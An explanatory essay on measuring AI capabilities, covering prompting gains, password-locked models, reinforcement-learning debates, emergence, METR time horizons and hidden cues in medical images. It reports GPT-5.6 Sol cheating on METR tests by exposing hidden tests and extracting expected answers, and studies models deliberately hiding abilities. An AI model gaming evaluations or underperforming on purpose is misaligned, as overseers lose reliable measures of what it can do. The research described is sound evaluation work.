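Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, ran most of their tests on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They prompted it twice for each question. The first prompt gave the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out some reasoning. The second prompt repeated the first prompt and the reasoning, then ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that a program could pick out the answer. For comparison, they also asked for the answer without the reasoning step.

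| Test | Asked directly | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking a coin through four possible flips | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The coin result overstates the benefit of reasoning step by step. Guessing whether the coin is still heads up would be right about half the time, so the direct score of 12.8% suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. When Kojima and colleagues changed the closing phrase to "The answer is", the direct score rose to 53.8% and the step-by-step score fell slightly, to 87.8%. On StrategyQA, another set of yes-or-no questions, the new phrase alone raised the direct score from 12.7% to 54.3%, and reasoning step by step then added nothing. But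 the phrase made little difference on MultiArith, where the direct score reached only 22.7%.

The usual explanation for the large gains is that a model that answers at once has to do the whole calculation before its first word. If it writes out the steps, it can do one small calculation at a time and use the results it has already written. The written steps may not accurately describe the model's computation. The added sentence is the same for every problem, so it cannot have given the answers away as Clever Hans's questioners did.

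The two-year interval applies to the GPT-3 family as a whole, but text-davinci-002 was a newer member, with training data up to June 2021. A few months before Kojima's tests, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had also shown that models reason better after seeing several worked examples. Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were unnecessary, and that the same sentence worked on Google's large model PaLM, raising its MultiArith score from 25.5% to 66.1%.

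### What a failed test can establish

Text-davinci-002's MultiArith score rose to 33.8% when the prompt included eight solved examples that gave only the answers, and to 93.0% when the examples also included the reasoning. The same model therefore scored 17.7%, 33.8%, 78.7% or 93.0% on the same questions, depending on the prompt.

If S(*e*) is a model's score under one method of elicitation *e*, then

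S(*e*) ≤ max S(*e*′)

where the maximum is over every method *e*′ that anyone could achieve. A test reports the left side. What people usually want to know is the right side, and nobody can try every method. That is why a test score is a lower bound.

One success is enough to prove an ability, as long as the model did not get the answer by luck, from memory or from the prompt, but a failure shows only that this attempt to elicit the ability failed. Even many failures with one prompt don't establish how the model would do with another. If a model fails 300 times in a row with the same prompt, we can be about 95% confident that its success rate with that prompt is below 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05, but its success rate with a different prompt remains uncertain. Failure would be even weaker evidence of inability if the model underperformed on purpose.

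Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well, whether or not anyone knows that prompt. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a fair test of a model's French could ask it to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary in the prompt.

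If skilled people try methods that usually work and still fail to find an ability, the model probably lacks it. How likely this is depends on how often those methods find abilities that are present. Measuring that requires models with hidden abilities that somebody already knows about.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by deliberately hiding the abilities. For their coding experiment they used a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, which could program fairly well, and Pythia-1B, a much smaller model that could not. They fine-tuned the DeepSeek model (trained it further) on examples that gave a good solution when the problem included a password, and otherwise the kind of bad solution that Pythia-1B produces. Anyone who tested the finished model without the password would have concluded that it programmed poorly.

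The experimenters then tried to recover the ability without using the password. They could measure exactly how much of it each attempt recovered, because they knew the model's score with the password. They did the same for competition mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and explaining mistakes in code. Each task had thousands of problems, and they kept a fifth of them for the final grading.

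On tasks that call for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. One example is too little to teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have restored an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on one subject usually restored performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

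Recovery failed, or stopped short, in several conditions:

- Weak examples did not restore full performance. After training on solutions by Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often far worse than they did with the password, however many examples they saw.
- On explaining mistakes in code, even good examples left a large gap.
- Examples from a subject that the experimenters had never locked did little to unlock the others.
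- With no examples, and only a program that marked answers right or wrong, success depended on the model getting some answers right to begin with.

In that last condition, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and a program chose the best 64 answers and trained the model on them. Repeating this cycle 50 times recovered most of the coding ability. In mathematics, the method worked badly when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems and so gave it hardly any right answers to learn from. When the locked model produced words at random, the method made no progress.

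Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these. The experimenters had just trained the good behaviour into the model, which may have made it unusually easy to bring out. In a separate test on tiny models, those that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it afterwards. The experiments also depended on someone having a good example or being able to recognise a good answer, and nobody has yet thought to look for either when a capability is unrecognised.

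### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, further training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its right and wrong answers. The trained models score much higher than their base models, which have learned only to predict text. Either the training adds new abilities or it brings out ones the base model already had.

Researchers on both sides use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

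pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

To estimate pass@*k*, researchers make *n* attempts, count the *c* right ones, and work out what fraction of all possible groups of *k* attempts would include a right one. With 2 right answers in 10 attempts, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no right answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Now suppose that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 60 of the problems and no chance on the other 40. These invented numbers give:

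| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 60% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it has enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in real models across several model families, sizes and training methods. They concluded that every line of reasoning the trained models used was already present in the base models. Training had made the good ones more frequent, but the trained models could no longer solve some problems that the base models could.

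Aayush Karan and Yilun Du supported this view with a different method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They left the base model's weights unchanged and sampled from it in a way that favoured answers to which it already gave a high probability. In effect, they raised the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescaled the results. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 84% and 16%. Real text has too many possible answers to list, so their program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. On problems in mathematics, coding and science, base models sampled this way came close to models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them.

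A model can get credit under pass@k when only one of its 256 answers is right, but this helps a person little if she has no way to check which one it is. Karan and Du's method also avoids this problem because it needs no checker, although it takes a lot more computation than ordinary sampling.

Critics of Yue's conclusion point out that enough attempts will produce a right answer by luck. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Somebody who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the answer to a given problem. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' rare successes and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if another model also judged its reasoning correct, the models trained with reinforcement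 learning outperformed the base models even with many attempts.

Others have tried to train past the base model's limits. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that the trained model solved some problems the base model never did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, has a teacher give guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new patterns reliable. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This is good evidence that training can take a model beyond what its base model does in 256 attempts. It is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues, because they wrote about ordinary reinforcement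 learning, which has no teacher to introduce new patterns.

The dispute is partly about how many attempts a base model should get before it counts as unable to solve a problem. A model that fails 256 times may still have a success rate of about 1%. But a program that typed random letters would also solve any problem eventually, so the claim that "the base model could already do it" is meaningless without a cut-off. Within the few hundred attempts that a laboratory can easily run, though, base models plainly have had abilities that could not be seen in their ordinary scores.

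### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A low success rate can also look like zero, which became important in the debate about how abilities arise as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It lists tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger models suddenly did well. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights scored close to zero on adding three-digit numbers and similar sums, while larger versions did much better. If abilities do arise this way, developers cannot predict them by extending a trend from smaller models.

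Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly come from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right independently with probability *q*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*^5. As *q* rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so a steady improvement in the underlying skill looks like a late jump.

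"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) examined abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. It found that over 92% of the apparent cases in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The jumps in arithmetic scores largely disappeared when answers could earn partial credit. Tests with many more questions showed that even small models did slightly better than chance.

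The all-or-nothing score is still the relevant one for somebody who needs the sum to be right. Evidence also suggests that some jumps do not depend on the scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their error at predicting text, the *L* of the training formula, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the error fell below a certain level, then rose, even when the score gave partial credit.

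Fine-tuning may give some warning of new abilities. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning models on a task makes the jump in performance appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In some cases, they could use small fine-tuned models to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

Many of the famous jumps came from how the tests were scored, and researchers still disagree about whether all of them did. Both sides accept that the large models have the abilities. On Schaeffer and colleagues' account, finer tests of smaller models could have revealed those abilities earlier, whereas on Du and colleagues' account, some of them would have shown no sign until the larger model existed. The original graphs also fit current practice less well, because they plot ability against a model's size or the computation spent on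 training it to predict text, and developers now get large gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can also miss an ability because it is too easy. METR, the organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives models over 100 software tasks and records how long people take to do the same ones. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One can write such a curve as

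P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. With *h* at one hour and β at 1, a model would complete 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The test can locate *h* only if the model fails some tasks and completes others. If a model completes nearly everything, a curve with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 may fit the results about equally well. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this had begun to happen with Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. By March, METR (2026) was warning that its results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling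 mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does on short-answer tasks when it cannot write out any reasoning. The available tasks gave a time horizon of 150 minutes, but few of them were long. Adding ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail them all lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, even though the model and its actual answers were the same.

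In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ran into a further problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It slipped code into trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, for example, and extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
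|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest of METR's three estimates is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The interval around the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

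Counting cheating as failure is sensible for finding out whether the model can do the task as set. But finding a way into a hidden test suite also takes skill, which a score of zero does not record. Like Clever Hans, the model displayed a different ability from the one the test was set up to measure.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, states that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but they suggest that harder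 tasks have restored some of the test's range.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measurements overstate what AI systems can do, because benchmarks favour neat tasks that a program can mark, whereas real work is messier. His main evidence comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. If the working-week horizon applied to these tasks, the agents should have completed well over half of them.

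Both claims can be true, because a score is a lower bound only for the kind of task in the test. A model can be better at neat tasks than its score shows and still be worse at messy ones than people would expect from that score. OpenAI's figures also vary by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures record how agents performed as the company's staff actually used them, so better elicitation might raise them too.

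### Searching for abilities automatically

All these tests begin with a person choosing a task. In 2025, Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune tried having a language model choose instead, with a method called automated capability discovery. The model proposes a new kind of task, gives it to a second model (or another copy of itself) and scores the answer. It then uses the earlier tasks to propose a different one. Applied to models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, the method produced thousands of tasks that revealed both abilities and surprising failures. People who checked a sample of the scores mostly agreed with them.

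This search is much wider than any team could carry out by hand, but the experimenter has learned from human text, so the tests it proposes probably resemble those people would propose. It also has to recognise a good answer. *EvalRx* (2026), which cites the 2025 work, uses AI agents to diagnose and repair faults in models. Searching for faults is easier, because whoever looks for one already has some idea of what the model should have done.

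METR's November results include a test in which models devised new evaluations of AI systems and METR's own researchers scored them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful. They wanted evaluations that would help their own work, which is a higher standard than devising an untried task, so the result does not rule out automated discovery. But it does suggest that for now the choice of what to test still depends mostly on people.

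## Image models that use cues people had not noticed

A network that analyses images can reach the right answer using a cue, a property of the image, that nobody has identified. In the cases that follow, people could easily name or check the answer, because hospitals record a patient's sex and race, the makers of a test set know what each picture shows, and the owner of a holiday photograph remembers where he took it. But they did not know which cue the network used. The ability to tell a patient's race from an X-ray also went unrecognised for years, although both the images and the networks were widely used.

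### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye clinics photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for diabetic damage and other diseases. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to predict facts about patients from these photographs. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published their Google preprint, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, the following year. The training images came from 48,101 people in UK Biobank, a British health study, and 236,234 patients of EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The networks were tested on images from another 12,026 people in UK Biobank and 999 EyePACS patients.

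The usual score for a yes-or-no prediction of this kind is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one man and one woman at random, and let *s* be the network's score for "male". Then

AUC = P(*s*(man) > *s*(woman))

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. For sex, the AUC was 0.97 in both groups of test patients.

Other predictions were much less impressive. The network's age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average in the British group, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age every time. It identified smokers with an AUC of 0.71. It barely improved on guessing the average for body-mass index, a measure of weight relative to height.

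To look for the cues, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that also map the parts of the image each prediction depends on most. Ophthalmologists examined maps for 100 images without knowing what the network was predicting. For blood pressure and smoking, the maps highlighted blood vessels, as a doctor might expect. For sex, they mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The maps narrow down where the cue is, but they don't show whether it is the disc's size, its colour or the vessels that cross it. They also describe the smaller networks, not the ones that scored 0.97.

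Poplin and colleagues did not test whether doctors could do the same task. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites experiments in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex.

The figure of 0.97 does not hold everywhere. The letter *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated it. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) then reported an AUC of 0.80 on 135,667 photographs from a mixed population of eye patients, and 0.90 on three-dimensional scans of the retina. So independent researchers have found the signal, but its strength depends on the patients, the amount of data and the kind of image.

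Dieck and colleagues were responding to a paper by Yamashita and colleagues, who had looked for factors in retinal photographs that people can use to determine sex. That work need not conflict with the ophthalmologists' failure, because a doctor who can't tell sex from a photograph at a glance may still do better than chance by measuring specific features.

The 2025 study tried to gain medical knowledge from the unknown cue. It trained networks to tell the sex of patients with diabetic retinopathy, then used them to investigate how the disease might look different in men and women. The networks did as well as earlier ones trained on larger, though still small, sets of photographs. One possible reason is that diseased retinas have differences between the sexes that healthy ones lack. If researchers can describe these differences, doctors can look for them without the network.

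### Race in X-rays

Most radiologists assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do so. They used patients' self-reported race and treated it as a social category rather than a biological one.

Their three main collections of chest X-rays came from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, and each had more than 220,000 images. When the researchers tested a network on new patients from the collection it was trained on, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients alike. On the other two collections, the AUC was still between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients in chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (AUC 0.81).

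Radiologists are much worse at this. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, 480 chest X-rays with equal numbers from each demographic group. The radiologists were fairly good at identifying sex, much worse at age and only marginally better than chance at race.

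The network might have picked up on differences between racial groups in average body size or in how often they had particular diseases. Gichoya and colleagues tested such explanations by trying to predict race from the suspected cue alone, and from images that lacked the cue.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | These two facts alone | 0.61 |
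| Disease | Diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Disease | X-rays on which doctors had found nothing wrong | 0.95 (Black patients) |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.96 (Black patients) |
| Age, sex, disease and body size | All of these together, without the image | 0.64 to 0.65 |

If predictions from the facts alone score low, those facts cannot account for the network's performance. The network does not need the suspected cue if it still scores high on the altered images.

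One result is less consistent with the others. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on a dataset in which the groups had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset this way usually means discarding images, which could itself lower the score, so it is hard to know how much of the drop is due to disease.

The researchers next tried to remove the signal by degrading the images. A low-pass filter keeps the large shapes in an image and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. The networks did well with either kind of image. Some of the high-pass images looked so blank that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays, but the networks still predicted race from them. Added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The networks did better than chance even on images shrunk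 to four pixels by four.

The signal was also spread across the image. When the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares and blanked out one at a time, the networks did almost as well as before. They often did nearly as well with a single square as with the whole image. Networks trained on images from a single hospital site or a single type of equipment also did well, which is evidence against the idea that the networks were only recognising which machine had produced the image.

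All this would make sense if the signal consisted of many weak cues. Suppose an X-ray contains *n* independent cues, each as weak as body-mass index, and that the values of each follow a bell curve. Then the best combination of them has

AUC = Φ(0.126 × √*n*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.126 is the number that makes the formula give 0.55 when *n* is 1. With 25 cues the AUC is about 0.74, with 100 it is about 0.90, and with 270 it is about 0.98. Someone who found and removed ten of the 270 would see hardly any change. Real cues usually overlap, so it might take more of them, and nobody has counted the cues in an actual X-ray. But the example shows how a network could be almost always right although every explanation that people test separately looks hopeless.

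### How the ability went unnoticed

Gichoya's networks could recognise race because the researchers had trained them to. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, used a probe to test whether networks built for ordinary medical work could already do it. The researchers took a network trained to detect disease, removed its last layer, froze all the other weights and trained a new last layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients. A network trained to recognise when two X-rays belonged to the same person gave 0.83.

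Later researchers got similar results. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.93 for predicting sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race, using a simple classifier trained on a diagnostic network's activations. Yang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients using CheXzero, which was trained on X-rays and doctors' reports without labels for disease or race.

All this was easy to miss because a diagnostic network outputs probabilities for a list of diseases, which does not include race. Its accuracy score compares those probabilities with doctors' diagnoses, so it would not reveal what else the activations contain. A radiologist checking the network's work sees the same X-ray but cannot tell the patient's race from it. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved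 671 AI-enabled devices for radiology by May 2024, so many people were in a position to notice.

To find the ability, somebody had to choose race as the label and obtain it for each patient. Banerjee and colleagues collected the race labels for the Stanford X-rays themselves. They found little earlier work on the question, and they suggest this is because radiologists neither routinely see a patient's race nor rely on it. One earlier study of knee X-rays had reported that its model could not identify race, which might have discouraged its readers from trying. Once the researchers had the labels, they needed only standard networks and standard training, and their models could identify race in the first three collections they tried.

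Finding information about race in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it for diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) compared networks trained to diagnose a single disease with one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Both kinds of network contained similar amounts of information about race. So training for diagnosis had added little, if any, of this information, and a probe can detect race from general-purpose visual features.

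Gichoya and colleagues also write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that lead to different outcomes for different groups. They infer this partly from earlier studies in which diagnostic models missed more disease in Black patients, and their own experiments did not test it. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero had larger gaps between groups in missed disease than radiologists did, and they think the information about race could explain these gaps. Better evidence than either would come from removing the pattern for race from the model's activations and checking whether the gap in diagnoses shrank.

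### The search for the cue, and whether people could learn it

Several groups have since tried to find out what in an X-ray reveals a patient's race, and much of the evidence concerns how hospitals take the images. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) gave their models only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, and the models could still identify race. The count doesn't show ribs or lungs, but it does depend on the exposure and on how software processed the image.

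*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the settings hospitals use to take X-rays influence how AI recognises race, and that correcting for these settings makes underdiagnosis less unequal. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that AI predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race. The race predictions did not carry over well from one institution to another and seemed to rely on other differences between the groups of patients.

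Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, automated the search. Their system takes two large sets of X-rays, such as those of patients from two racial groups. Vision and language models look at 20 images from each set and propose differences in words. A second program then scores how well each description *c* fits every image in both sets:

score(*c*) = average fit in set A − average fit in set B

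The best descriptions go back into the next round of proposals, together with close-ups of the relevant regions. For race, the system pointed to differences in how the images were taken rather than in anatomy.

That result agrees with the other work, but it needs further testing. Shen and colleagues tested their system on 57 pairs of image sets where radiologists already knew the difference. Its first answer was right 47% of the time, and 23% of the time on the hardest pairs. The system can also find only differences that can be put into words, and it may miss a signal made up of hundreds of faint differences.

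Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A social category can leave traces in many kinds of medical data, so there may be no single "race cue" to find.

Yang and colleagues deliberately gave their radiologists no practice, because they wanted to know what doctors notice without it, so their result leaves open whether doctors could learn to see the cue. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, gives some reason for optimism. He showed mammograms to people with no medical training and taught them only by giving feedback after each answer. They learned to detect certain patterns that indicate cancer, and their eye movements changed as they did so. Radiologists already look for cancer in mammograms, so this is not a test of an unknown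 cue. But it shows that people can learn a visual pattern from examples alone, without anyone describing it, which is also how the networks learned.

### Training on labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. An altered photograph of a dog still looks like the same dog to people, but the network outputs "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network is often responding to a real pattern that people cannot see. Many researchers had taken such errors for a malfunction.

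They distinguish two kinds of pattern. Take a task with two categories and write *y* = +1 for cats and *y* = −1 for dogs. Let *f*(*x*) be a number that measures some property of image *x*, scaled to average zero. The property is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

where E is the average over all images, so that *f* tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. It is robust if it stays useful after an opponent has made the worst small alteration δ to every image:

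E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

The shape of the ears would be a robust cue, because changing it would visibly alter the picture. A faint texture across the whole image might be useful but not robust, because tiny changes to thousands of pixels could reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either kind of cue.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, such as dogs, cats and ships. It went as follows:

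1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the photographs.
2. For each training photograph they picked a new category at random, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. They altered the pixels, within a limit too small for people to notice, to make the classifier output "cat". In symbols, they looked for the image *x*′ with the lowest error for the label "cat", subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.
4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat".
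5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on nothing but these altered photographs and their new labels.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

A person looking at the training set in step 5 would see dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs, with no visible connection between picture and label. Yet the new classifier scored 63.3% on ordinary photographs. If the alterations were meaningless noise, it should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing.

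| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each category always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifier had only the alterations to learn from, so these must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

The last row of the table is the best evidence. In this fixed version, every dog might be labelled "cat" in training. A classifier could learn those labels from visible shapes, but it would then label every dog in the test "cat" and score close to zero. Gabriel Goh objected to the random version by showing that a little information from visible shapes leaks into its new labels. His objection doesn't apply to the fixed version, where any such leak would lower the score.

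Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They built a training set that kept mainly the patterns used by a robust classifier, and ordinary training on it produced a network that was much harder to fool. They also suggested why an image made to fool one network often fools others, which is presumably that the networks pick up the same faint patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled photographs were also most easily fooled by images made for the original network.

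Not every adversarial example works like this. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

There is also a question about what "real" means here. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a pattern could help on the test because of how people had gathered or compressed the pictures and have nothing to do with cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the patterns are predictive and calls for a theory of such artefacts. The X-ray research met the same difficulty with exposure settings. (Similar questions come up about faint signals in text and about the features of models trained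 on biological data.)

### What people can see in the altered images

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns "incomprehensible to humans", by which they mean that people do not perceive them. That is a much weaker claim than saying people could never understand them, and even it needs some qualification.

In 2019 Chaz Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people images made to fool networks and asked them to guess which label a machine would choose. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the participants picked the machine's label well above chance for most of the images. But many of these images were abstract patterns or what looked like television static, not photographs with invisible alterations. Participants could also guess that a machine would call a striped yellow pattern a school bus without thinking it looked much like one.

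In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues at Google showed people two subtly altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat, although neither showed a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, though most would presumably have said they were guessing. This means that human vision responds weakly to some of the patterns that networks respond to strongly.

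These findings suggest that the gap between people and networks is more a difference in sensitivity than a missing concept. They do not show that people could use the patterns well enough to match the classifier that scored 63.3%.

### Guessing where a photograph was taken

In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a street scene and guess where it is. In spring 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that o3, then OpenAI's newest model, had identified a beach in California from a photograph of little more than sand, sea and a kite. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander then tested the model himself and described the test in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on Astral Codex Ten.

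Alexander took the first picture from Google Street View and the others from his own old photographs, which were not online. He pasted screenshots into a drawing program and saved them again to remove any hidden location data, and flipped them left to right to make matching harder. Only one picture came from within a thousand miles of his home. He used Piper's long prompt, which told the model to list what was in the picture, keep several hypotheses open and look for evidence against the leading one.

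| Picture | Where it was | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, then a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Correct, to within about 8 km |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, offered as a typical example |
| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
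| A close-up of brown water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges (the Mekong came fourth) |
| The house with the lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The rocks are the most striking success. The model did worse on the house than on the plain, although the house offers far more clues. When Alexander looked up the street in Minnesota, it looked very like his old neighbourhood. Six pictures are too few to estimate an accuracy rate, and his readers had mixed results. One reader, whose test appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, tried five photographs. The model got one exactly right and another in the right country, put two in the wrong part of the Mediterranean, and placed the last on the wrong continent even after a hint.

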